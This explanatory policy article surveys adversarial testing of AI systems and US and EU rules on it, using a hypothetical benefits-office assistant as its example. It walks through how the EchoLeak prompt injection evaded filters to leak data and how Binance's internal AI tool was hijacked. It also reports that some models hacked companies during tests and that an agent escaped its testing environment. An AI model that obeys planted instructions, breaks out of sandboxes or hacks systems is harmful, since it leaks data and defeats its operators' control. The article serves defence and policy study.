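# Resistance Testing of AI Systems in National Digital Security Policy

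## What is resistance testing of an AI system?

Resistance testing means attacking an AI system, with the permission of whoever runs it, to find out how well it withstands an adversary. Testers write misleading inputs, plant instructions where the system will read them, and tamper with its data. They record which attempts work, how often, and what damage follows. Resistance testing is part of digital security (also called cybersecurity), the protection of digital systems and the activities that depend on them.

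"Resistance testing" describes the activity but is not a standard term. Official documents mostly use other names, which do not all mean the same thing.

### One activity, several names

Resistance testing of an AI system is most often called adversarial testing or AI red teaming. Red teaming began in military exercises, and security specialists borrowed the term for simulated attacks that expose a computer system's weaknesses before criminals find them. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), which describes open-source software for testing the security of AI, treats the two names as synonyms. In law and policy, their meanings differ somewhat.

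The EU AI Act uses the term "adversarial testing." Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing in order to identify and reduce that risk. Systemic risk comes from a model's high-impact capabilities and includes risks to public health, public security and society as a whole. A tester working under Article 55 may well try to trick a model into breaking its rules, which tests its resistance, but the purpose is to reduce the harm the model could do across a whole market, not to check whether one particular office's records are safe. The testers may be the provider's own staff or independent outsiders, according to Recital 114 on the European Commission's site.

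American officials tend to use the term "red teaming", and they use it more loosely. *AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cyber defence agency CISA, calls it a foundational component of safety and security evaluation, meant to show how an AI system can "fail or be exploited". This definition is broader than resistance testing because a system can fail without being attacked. The paper also places red teaming within TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation), the US government's umbrella term for checking a system.

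The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, uses both terms, but for different jobs. The military and intelligence leadership must submit standard TEVV methods for AI within 120 days. Separately, agencies may hold "joint AI red-team exercises" with willing companies to help them protect their most advanced technology. Threats the memorandum mentions include malicious distillation, in which a rival trains a copy of a model on the original's answers. The memorandum lists the exercises alongside personnel vetting and the physical security of data centres, so their main purpose seems to be protecting a company's technology from theft. So a reader who learns that a government "red-teamed" an AI still has to find out what the testers attacked and what they would have counted as a success.

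### Models, systems and agents

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into a label or a letter into a summary. An AI system is a model together with the data, software, permissions and people around it when it is in use. Similarly, under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model becomes an AI system only with further components, such as a user interface.

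An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or changing records, as well as answering questions. EU law does not define the word. The European Commission notes that people use it informally for different kinds of artefacts, but expects that an agent will typically count as an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models then apply to agents as they do to other AI.

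The distinction between a model and a system matters a great deal for testing. Suppose a letter tells whoever processes it to replace the bank account on file. If someone pastes that letter into a chat window, the worst the model can do is produce a bad summary, which a person then reads. If the same model can edit the records, the same mistake sends somebody's rent money to a stranger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), the US government's standard vocabulary of attacks on AI, covers models with access to private data or with tools whose use has real-world consequences. It states that the impact of an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model itself.

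A test of the model alone can also make a system look worse than it is. If the office's software blocks every change of bank account until the claimant confirms it by telephone, no money moves even if the letter deceives the model every time. The same test would make a system with careless permissions look better than it is. Model tests are still useful because a developer can run them before it has any customers, and the results help everyone who builds on that model. But they cannot replace a test of the deployed system with its real permissions, documents and staff.

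### An example: the benefits office's assistant

Imagine a public benefits office that receives thousands of letters a week. It has licensed a language model (a model trained to read and produce text) from an outside company and connected it to its case-management software to serve as an assistant. When a letter arrives, the assistant reads it, opens the sender's case file and writes a summary for a caseworker. It also makes routine updates by itself, such as recording a new address, a new bank account or the arrival of a missing payslip. A caseworker still grants or refuses each claim, but usually reads the assistant's summary first. Because the assistant can update case files, it is an agent.

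The office has several assets worth attacking. The obvious one is money, since the bank details in a file determine where a payment goes. The files also contain people's incomes, illnesses and home addresses, and some of those people are hiding from someone. Caseworkers need the files and summaries to be accurate, and the service has to keep running because many claimants cannot wait a month for a payment.

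An attacker can most easily reach the assistant through the letter itself, since anyone can mail one. Attachments and scanned forms work the same way. It takes more effort to attack through the guidance documents the assistant consults, the chat box staff use to question it, old letters if the office uses them for further training, the model as the supplier delivers it, or the servers the assistant runs on.

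Different attackers can use different routes, so testers begin with a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can access. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks in much the same way, by the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge, but also by the type of AI system and the stage of its life when the attack occurs. For the benefits office, a first set of threat models might look like this.

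| Attacker | Wants | Knows | Can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant | A higher payment, or to skip a check | The public forms and guidance | Their own letters and attachments |
| A fraud ring | Other people's payments | How the office reacted to earlier letters | Many letters, under many names |
| A violent former partner | A claimant's new address | The claimant's name and date of birth | Letters that pretend to come from the claimant |
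| A dishonest employee | A favour for a friend, or data to sell | Office procedures and the assistant's instructions | The staff chat box and the guidance documents |
| A foreign intelligence service | Files on many citizens, or a halt to payments | Possibly the model itself | The supplier, the training data, the servers |

The choice of rows limits what a test can establish. If the testers only send letters as a claimant would, a good result is no evidence that the system can resist the dishonest employee. The Cipher Brief's *Why Generative AI Requires a New Security Testing Strategy*, an opinion column, advises testers to settle the threat model before they argue about methods, or at least to fit the scope of the test to it.

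### Failure without an attacker

Reliability testing measures how often a system goes wrong in ordinary use. The White House's June memorandum defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". The assistant might misread bad handwriting or confuse two claimants with the same surname, even if nobody means the office harm. Vassilev and colleagues do not cover such flaws, including inaccuracy.

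Reliability tests and resistance tests can lead to very different assessments of the same weakness. Suppose the assistant misreads one letter in ten thousand in a way that changes a bank account. An office might tolerate that rate in a reliability test, which covers the letters people happen to write, because such letters turn up rarely and by accident. But a fraudster who discovers which wording causes the misreading will use it in every letter, so a resistance test looks for the worst letter somebody can devise.

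"Robustness" is a confusing term here because it can cover both attacks and other causes of failure. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), machine learning research on robustness deals with undesired changes in a model's outputs, whether their causes are adversarial or not. The White House memorandum also defines the term broadly, as a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. Vassilev and colleagues, however, use it for the ability to withstand attacks. A supplier can therefore honestly call a model robust because it passed tests with blurred scans and spelling mistakes, while the buyer may take this to mean that the model can resist fraudsters.

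### The servers and the model

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into computers and networks. The testers look for faults such as unpatched software, weak passwords and databases open to the internet. These faults also matter for AI, because an intruder who controls the server can read the case files or replace the model without having to trick the model. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies chapter on AI in the US Air Force, lists entry through the surrounding system as the first and most important risk.

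The same chapter recommends that traditional cybersecurity testing also include attacks on the AI component's own availability, integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In the benefits office, for example, a letter with planted instructions arrives through the proper channel in a permitted format. The assistant reads it, as it should, and updates the file using a valid account with the correct permissions. A penetration tester could inspect each step and find nothing broken, because the fault lies in how the model interprets the text. The Cipher Brief column goes further and calls traditional red teaming "not adequate for AI". That is fair if it means that traditional methods are not enough by themselves, but the office still needs penetration testing.

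### What a model could do for an attacker

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or break into a network. The model acts as the attacker, whereas in a resistance test it is the target, or part of it. Headlines about "AI security testing" can refer to either kind of test. The US voluntary framework of August 2026 is an example of capability evaluation.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers within the 60 days. Under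 this framework, developers can ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government.

The agencies met the deadline. According to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that the details were final but did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. The tests are meant to gauge the offensive capabilities of the most advanced models before they are released, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). Rozen noted that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier that some of its models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity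 tests, and that OpenAI had reported that an agent escaped its testing environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

Outsiders know little more than that. The White House planned to show the details only to companies in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) that the framework had still not been published by 10 September. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing.

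The unpublished text may include some resistance tests, but the public order calls for a measure of hacking ability. The benefits office could not use that measure to judge whether its assistant is safe. A model might release a case file in response to an instruction planted in a letter, or ignore every such instruction, regardless of how well it can hack.

When a model has dangerous skills and rules against using them for strangers, estimating the risk of misuse requires both a capability evaluation and a resistance test. The capability evaluation measures how much an attacker would gain by getting past the rules, and the resistance test measures how hard that is.

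Using AI to find flaws in software can also be confused with resistance testing, and the White House order includes this use too. The order sets up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, and it directs budget officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities. In that work, AI is the testing tool, and the system being tested is usually ordinary software. If the benefits office has an AI scan its web server, it learns nothing about the security of its AI assistant. Using AI to test an AI system is resistance testing, however, because the target is an AI. Lempinen and colleagues, for example, used one language model to strengthen attacks on another.

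### The main attacks, and why testers repeat them

Testers of AI systems draw on a fairly stable list of attacks.

- Evasion: altering an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong, as when small changes to an image turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign for a car's vision model.
- Poisoning: tampering with training data or with the model so that it later misbehaves. A backdoor is poisoning that a chosen trigger activates.
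- Prompt injection: planting instructions in text that a language model reads, so that it serves the attacker and not its operator.
- Jailbreak: an input by which a user gets a model to break its own rules, for instance by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play.
- Data extraction: drawing out training data, hidden instructions or private files that the model can reach.
- Model extraction: reconstructing a model, or a close copy, from its answers.
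- Availability attack: making the system slow, expensive or useless.
- Supply chain attack: corrupting a component, such as the model, before it reaches the operator.

These categories overlap. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks mainly by what they violate, and for generative AI (models that produce content such as text and images) they list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A sentence planted in a letter could cause the assistant to stall, falsify a file or leak one, depending on the instruction it contains.

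A single attempt proves little, whichever attack the testers choose. Most language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same letter can produce a correct summary in one run and a changed bank account in the next. Lempinen and colleagues therefore argue that testers should combine many runs under the same conditions. Their software lets the user set the number, because every run takes computing time. If an attack works one time in twenty, a single trial will miss it 95% of the time, and even a series of twenty independent trials will miss it more than a third of the time. Such misses matter because the fraud ring can send many letters and needs only one to succeed.

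Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. This rate depends on chance and also on whether the attacker adapts. Real attackers see what fails and change it. A tester can copy them with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence and revised until it works or the budget runs out. Sending the same fifty letters a hundred times each gives a precise success rate for those letters, but it doesn't measure how often the fraud ring's new letters would succeed.

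## Why do governments treat attacks on AI systems as a separate security problem?

The case for treating attacks on AI systems as a separate security problem rests on how much public work now passes through AI and on four features of these systems. Their flaws often lie in learned behaviour, which a software patch cannot remove. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Many agencies share a few models, so one attack can work in many places. An AI agent may also have permissions that let it act on a wrong answer. Ordinary software, which governments have tested for much longer, shares some of these features, so the case for separate treatment depends largely on how much AI systems differ from it.

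### How much public work depends on AI

In 2025 NASCIO, the association of US state technology chiefs, surveyed 51 state and territory chief information officers. Of these, 82% reported that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Employees typically use it to summarise documents, answer email, write code and manage schedules. The article quotes researchers who warn that such tools are attractive targets because they often have privileged access to systems and data.

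The survey measures how widespread the tools are, not how much states depend on them. A state counts towards the 82% whether ten employees use a chatbot or ten thousand do. A breakdown of the benefits office's assistant delays payments if caseworkers can still read the letters, but stops them if the office has cut those caseworkers' jobs.

A public comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, takes federal agencies' adoption of AI agents as given and addresses only how to manage the risk (FDD, 2026). It lists backdoors, planted instructions and poisoned data among the ways to attack agents. However, governments also depend on email and payroll software. Heavy reliance on a system makes a successful attack more damaging, but it does not show that the attack needs a new kind of test.

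### Flaws that a patch does not remove

Programmers can usually fix a fault in ordinary software by finding and correcting the faulty lines, then sending every user the correction. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) traces common software vulnerabilities to specific, isolated mistakes, such as a badly configured access control. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training rather than from lines a programmer can correct, and developers can seldom tell which of those numbers make the model obey an instruction in a letter it is reading.

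The developer can train the model further on the attacks that testers found. Those attacks then usually succeed less often, but other wordings may still work. Sinha and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which are models that label pictures. Researchers had studied doctored images for more than a decade but had made little progress in getting classifiers to resist them. The problem is worse for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

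A repeat test is less conclusive for an AI model than for ordinary software. If a programmer repairs a faulty password check and the same attack then fails, the problem is more or less solved. But after a supplier retrains a model, a new letter may still get through even if the letters the tester previously used to attack it no longer work.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that some ordinary technology also has lasting flaws. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other where to send internet traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. The same approach works for AI, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, whereas such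 flaws are the exception in ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest recording each unpatchable weakness as a class, with particular attacks listed under it, so that nobody assumes that blocking one attack fixes the whole class.

Spring and Bawa, the CISA authors, object that ordinary software is unpredictable as well. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Race conditions are intermittent and hard to reproduce, and it can be difficult to tell which lines of code need changing. Testers were therefore repeating trials to find such faults long before language models existed.

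Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a single procedure that decides a non-trivial property for every possible program. They go too far in taking this to mean that one cannot in general prove any such property of a program in advance. Engineers can still prove that a particular program is secure, as they have for seL4, the core of an operating system. This is much harder for an assistant that reads letters, partly because somebody would first have to define, in terms a proof could check, what counts as obeying a letter rather than reporting what it says.

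### Instructions that arrive as data: EchoLeak

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any outside documents as one stream of text. A well-written database program, by contrast, keeps its commands separate from the data it stores, so a customer's surname that looks like a command does no harm. Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority, which helps but does not create the same separation. This is probably the best reason for treating AI systems separately, because the weakness comes from the same ability that makes an assistant useful. For example, to record a new address from a letter, an assistant has to act on what it reads there.

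EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how such a weakness can lead to a data leak. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's email and files. Aim Labs, the research group of the Israeli company Aim Security, found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published its account in June.

The attack began with an ordinary email from outside the organisation. It contained instructions worded as if for the human recipient. This wording got them past Microsoft's filter for messages addressed to an AI. The recipient did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot's search function retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the planted instructions, the model picked out sensitive information from those documents and wrote it into the web address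 of an image. The recipient's browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image. Microsoft also had defences against this last step, but Aim Labs found a link format that Microsoft's filter missed, and a Microsoft service on the list of permitted addresses that would forward the request to the attacker.

Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711, rated it critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, but nobody has shown that a criminal or a spy used it.

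How far the AI is to blame is open to argument. The link filter and the list of permitted addresses are ordinary web security, and repairing either would have stopped this leak without changing the model. But a conventional tester who found those two gaps might have rated them as minor, since a gap in a link filter does little harm until something inside the organisation starts writing secrets into links. A tester who looked only at the model would have seen it follow a stranger's instructions, but might not have known that anything could get out. Sinha and colleagues make the general point that parts which are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination.

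### A few models in many offices

Only a few companies train the most capable models, and agencies buy those models or products built on them. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed with the US General Services Administration to offer ChatGPT to every federal executive agency for $1 for one year. An attacker can buy access to the same model, test prompts privately until one works, and then send it to every office that uses the model.

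Developers also repeat one another's mistakes. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Training data is another common point of failure. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in an earlier report that large general-purpose models are especially open to poisoning when developers collect their training data from public sources. The companies GAO met disclosed little about that data, so an agency that buys such a model can hardly check the data for poisoning.

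That many agencies use the same models is a weaker reason to treat attacks on AI separately than it first appears. A wording that fools the model may achieve nothing in an office whose assistant lacks permission to act on it. Ordinary software is also widely shared. Spring and Bawa mention a 2021 flaw in NGINX, a popular web server, in which changing a few bytes of network traffic could give an attacker total control of the machine. Sharing can also help defenders, since Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak protected all its customers at once without any work on their part. Using the same models gives agencies a good reason to share test results, but it doesn't set AI apart from web servers.

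### Permissions: the Binance theft

The harm an agent's mistake can do depends on its permissions. The Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in a column for the news site iNews24, concludes from this that companies should separate permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. He adds that a valid login does not prove that the work is legitimate, because an attacker can misuse an account that the company properly gave to its AI.

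The largest recorded incident involving a victim's own AI tool is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the attack, based on the company's incident report. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he worked on and with whom. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, claiming to represent a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked him to download a coding test that contained malicious software.

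On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. Nearly four hours after the first theft, they were still taking money while Binance tried to lock its systems, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

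Binance has confirmed that its own AI tool helped the attackers spread from one computer to others. Press accounts such as Betz (2026), *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto*, rely on the company's statement, which leaves out the detail that matters most to a tester: how the attackers got the tool to help them. They may have planted instructions that the tool obeyed, or they may have typed requests into it from the engineer's machine, in which case the tool worked as designed but treated them as an employee. "Hijacking" covers both. A test with planted letters and documents would look for the first, whereas the second calls for a test in which the attacker already has an employee's account, much like the dishonest employee at the benefits office.

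People also disagree about how much AI mattered. Binance founder Changpeng Zhao responded that AI makes hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, lists a tampered tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad permission, and argues that none of them required an AI model. He says the only new element is that the victim had AI. Segal sells protection against suspicious video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand the attack. Still, the published timeline fits his account better than Zhao's, because no step in it depended on the attackers having their own AI, although they may have used some without Binance knowing.

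As for who they were, the FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, and North Korea denies it.

Segal calls the Binance incident the first large one to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI. The security company Wiz documented one of the smaller incidents that came earlier, in August 2025, when attackers hid code in Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The code used the AI coding assistants already installed on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. In both cases the attackers first needed access to the computer, which they got by conventional means.

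### The Government Accountability Office's assessment

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), released on 20 November, is mainly about how attackers and defenders use AI, what difficulties the defenders have and what policymakers could do about them. Readers could easily mistake it for official evidence on attacks against AI systems, but neither of its two example incidents was such an attack. In June 2026, attackers set several AI agents to test malicious software against security products. In February, an unskilled attacker used commercial AI services and stolen passwords to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

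GAO's main finding about AI as a target is that generative AI introduces new risks that "can expand the attack surface", the set of points where an attacker can try to get in. In a webinar that MeriTalk reported on, Jennifer Franks, GAO's director of information technology and cybersecurity, advised agencies to secure the model together with its data, prompts, interfaces and the actions that follow from its output. Her advice comes close to the distinction between a model and a system.

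Several of GAO's 16 policy options also make sense only if the AI itself can go wrong or be fooled. One would keep autonomous and nondeterministic AI (AI that may answer the same input differently each time) out of consequential functions until it is certified. Others would require human authorisation for consequential actions, and a rule-based or manual fallback for critical functions in case the AI fails. GAO lists these options without recommending any of them, and they are meant for cybersecurity tools, not assistants in benefits offices.

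The certification option is also difficult because, as GAO itself reports, there are no widely accepted criteria for judging the offensive or defensive capabilities of generative AI, and defenders find AI security tools "difficult to test". Even good criteria would measure only how well a tool attacks or defends, so certification would also require measuring how well the tool withstands attack.

### The case for ordinary testing

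Spring and Bawa want AI testing to remain part of software testing, which has more than forty years of practice. They point out that automatic brakes already have to handle slick roads and unexpected pedestrians, so designers of safety-critical software know about strange inputs. They accept that AI requires some adaptation, but find none of the differences "so large as to warrant a drastically different approach". A separate testing process would also take up organisations' time and money.

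They are right about the administration of a test. Someone still has to agree on its scope, record the results, assign the repairs and check them, and the benefits office gains nothing from doing all that twice under different names. But their claim covers only strategy and operations, and leaves the tools and techniques to be developed. Much of the difficulty of testing an AI system lies in those techniques, because a fraudster can study the system and keep changing a letter until the system fails, which a slick road can't do to a car's brakes.

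Sinha and colleagues agree that AI red teaming belongs within cybersecurity, but they put more emphasis on what is new about it. They call it a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, and note that the field has already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices. As evidence, they cite an earlier review in which none of the 69 papers on conventional red teams described an attack on an AI component. All 99 papers on AI red teams did, but none reported agreeing the terms of the test beforehand or scanning the rest of the system for weaknesses. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what testers do in practice, but the review suggests that each group examines only part of the system.

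Some researchers would keep the groups apart, with separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for finding them. They fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest path, whatever the defenders call it. The EchoLeak and Binance cases support them, since each combined an AI system with ordinary weaknesses. But handing AI to the conventional teams does not give them the skill to test it, and the absence of any attack on an AI component in 69 papers suggests that they would need a lot of help.

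The seemingly stronger support for ordinary methods comes from attacks made with AI. The attacker in GAO's February example had little skill and got in through gaps in basic security, which a second login check would probably have closed. One of GAO's policy options is to apply fundamental security practices better. The National Academies also called in 2026 for a higher baseline of security across society to counter threats from AI.

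That advice should determine what an agency pays for first, because an office with weak passwords has more urgent problems than planted letters. But the advice addresses attacks made with AI, and an agency that follows it still won't know how well an AI system would resist an attack. Good practice would have helped at Binance, where separate machines for untrusted code and narrower permissions might have interrupted the attack. It would have helped less against the EchoLeak email, whose instructions came through a permitted channel and contained no malicious software. Limiting what an assistant can reach is also good practice, and probably the best protection available, but an office won't see why the limit is necessary until it knows that an assistant may follow instructions in a letter.

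The weakest part of the case for separate treatment is the limited record of actual harm. In *Safeguarding AI*, an older primer for policymakers, Fatima considers red teaming and managing known vulnerabilities paramount, and notes that researchers often study attacks on AI in controlled settings. EchoLeak fits that description, and Binance's AI tool was one step in a long, otherwise conventional attack. But a short list of incidents is weaker evidence that harm is rare than it would be for ordinary break-ins, because attacks on AI can go unrecognized. When a planted sentence makes the benefits office's assistant change a bank account, nothing unusual appears in the log, and the office may blame the missing payment on a clerical error.

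## What do national strategies and laws require?

In December 2026, few offices were required to test their AI assistants' resistance to attack. Without a requirement, an office that cannot tell from its logs whether anyone has attacked its assistant may never test it. The EU AI Act contains the most explicit duty to attack an AI on purpose, but it applies to companies that provide the largest general-purpose models, not to the offices that use them. A US directive requires military and intelligence agencies to test all the AI they adopt, but its public text leaves the methods to documents that may stay classified. Elsewhere, governments mostly recommend adversarial testing or promise to consider new rules.

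### A scale for red-teaming requirements

A strategy, a law and a guidance note can all mention red teaming and create very different obligations. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, propose a way to compare them. They designed their framework with seven countries and the EU in mind. It scores all of a government's official documents together, so that nobody can pick out the most flattering one. One item concerns red teaming and has five steps:

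1. The policy does not mention red teaming.
2. It encourages red teaming but does not define it.
3. It mentions red teaming and gives some guidelines.
4. It defines the requirements clearly.
5. Its requirements are comprehensive and include specific methods and scenarios.

An evaluator may give the lowest score only after a defined search has found nothing. If the search leaves it unclear whether a provision exists, the item counts as "not scorable". This rule is sensible for security policy, where provisions missing from the public text may be classified.

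The scale measures how detailed a requirement is, and the framework scores enforceability separately, so a voluntary guide with many worked scenarios could reach the top step. A law that makes testing compulsory in a single phrase has no obvious place on the scale, because step 2 is for encouragement and step 3 requires guidelines. The scale also does not distinguish between red-team targets, so a government that has experts test whether a model can hack can score the same as one that has them attack a benefits system.

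The item also hardly affects a country's total score. Safety is one of five equally weighted categories, red teaming and auditing is one of five criteria within it, and this item is one of four under that criterion, so it carries 1% of the weight. A country that moved from the bottom step to the top on this item would gain 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Readers therefore can't infer from the overall score what a government requires of testers.

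### The US national security memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11, the national security memorandum on AI, on 5 June 2026. It applies to the Department of War (formerly Defense), the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. Its "assurance" pillar, one of four, requires these agencies to make sure all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable by design. They must also use testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure the confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability of their AI systems.

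This duty is broad, but it is less clear whether it includes testing resistance. Nobody can properly judge a system's confidentiality or integrity without considering attackers, and the White House text includes adversarial attacks in its definition of what AI incident response must address. But the memorandum defines neither red teaming nor adversarial testing, and an agency could arguably satisfy its wording with tests on ordinary inputs. The public text would probably score 2 on the five-step scale.

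The pillar is more specific about suppliers. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The restriction on modification matters most to testers because their results hold only for the version they attacked. A supplier that replaces the model can make earlier results worthless without anyone in the agency noticing. A benefits office lacks this protection unless it negotiates the same clause.

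The first deadlines fell after 90 days, on 3 September. By then officials had to draw up a roadmap for computing resources, which should include an AI test range for national security uses if Congress provides the money. After 120 days, on 3 October, the standard TEVV methods were due, along with a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices and partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships "may include" joint red-team exercises, so these are optional for both the agencies and the companies.

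No public version of the TEVV methods or the baseline practices seems to have appeared by early December. The agencies may still have met the October deadline, which was for submitting the methods to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, who review them before publication "where appropriate". The methods may also be classified. The memorandum does not provide for publishing the test results.

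More binding detail may come from the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. According to ExecutiveGov, the president signed a second memorandum a week after NSPM-11, under which the committee sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for all national security systems, issues directives and standards, and oversees how agencies carry them out. NSPM-11 already required the committee and the White House budget director to issue a policy on the governance of AI in those systems. A directive from this committee is a likely source of any future explicit requirement that agencies run adversarial tests.

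In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials differ on how much the memorandum changes. Vinh Nguyen, who was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), points out that the Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for voluntary testing. In his view, the new approach brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the policy itself.

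Nguyen is right about the agencies' own systems, but companies still have a voluntary route under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed three days before the memorandum. Nguyen also says the security agencies will build independent evaluation. The public text provides for methods, research and a test range, but it does not require the testers to be independent of the agency that wants to use the system. That is a serious omission, because the memorandum's first pillar is fast adoption, and an agency in a hurry has a reason to prefer an easy test. Nguyen wants Congress to write the assurance mechanisms into law and fund independent evaluation. Horowitz has doubts about implementation, because he thinks a framework of human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks.

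### Other American rules and plans

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as Prabhakar and colleagues note, so most civilian agencies work under executive policy. The main document is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, a category that generally includes AI that largely determines who gets a government benefit. Agencies had a year to put this and other minimum practices in place. The tests must reflect how the system is likely to perform in real use, which is closer to reliability testing than to resistance testing. For example, a federal benefits office would have to test whether its assistant summarises letters correctly, but M-25-21 does not expressly require it to test the assistant on a letter with planted instructions.

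Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary capability evaluations for AI developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for building the classified benchmark, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. It is unclear how many companies have agreed to take part. In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not reveal which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

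American strategies add goals but few requirements. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 actions, including research on adversarial robustness and a hackathon in which academics would look for security vulnerabilities in AI systems. Both would be resistance work, but the plan only recommends them to agencies and sets no dates. The Cyber Strategy for America, which the White House published in March 2026, is a short statement of priorities. It promises to secure the technology on which AI runs but does not tell any agency to test a particular system.

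### The EU AI Act: resistance without a prescribed attack

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit weaknesses and alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must address poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality. The article describes resistance more directly than the other texts in this comparison, but it does not specify an attack that would test whether a system is resistant.

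Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before they put it on the market or into service, using measures and thresholds defined in advance. A provider would find it hard to demonstrate resistance without attacking the system, but the Act does not specify how skilled the attackers should be or how long they should try. Technical standards are supposed to settle much of this.

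The list of high-risk uses includes AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. If a benefits office connects a licensed model to its own software and puts the result into service under its own name, the office itself is probably the provider and has to do the testing.

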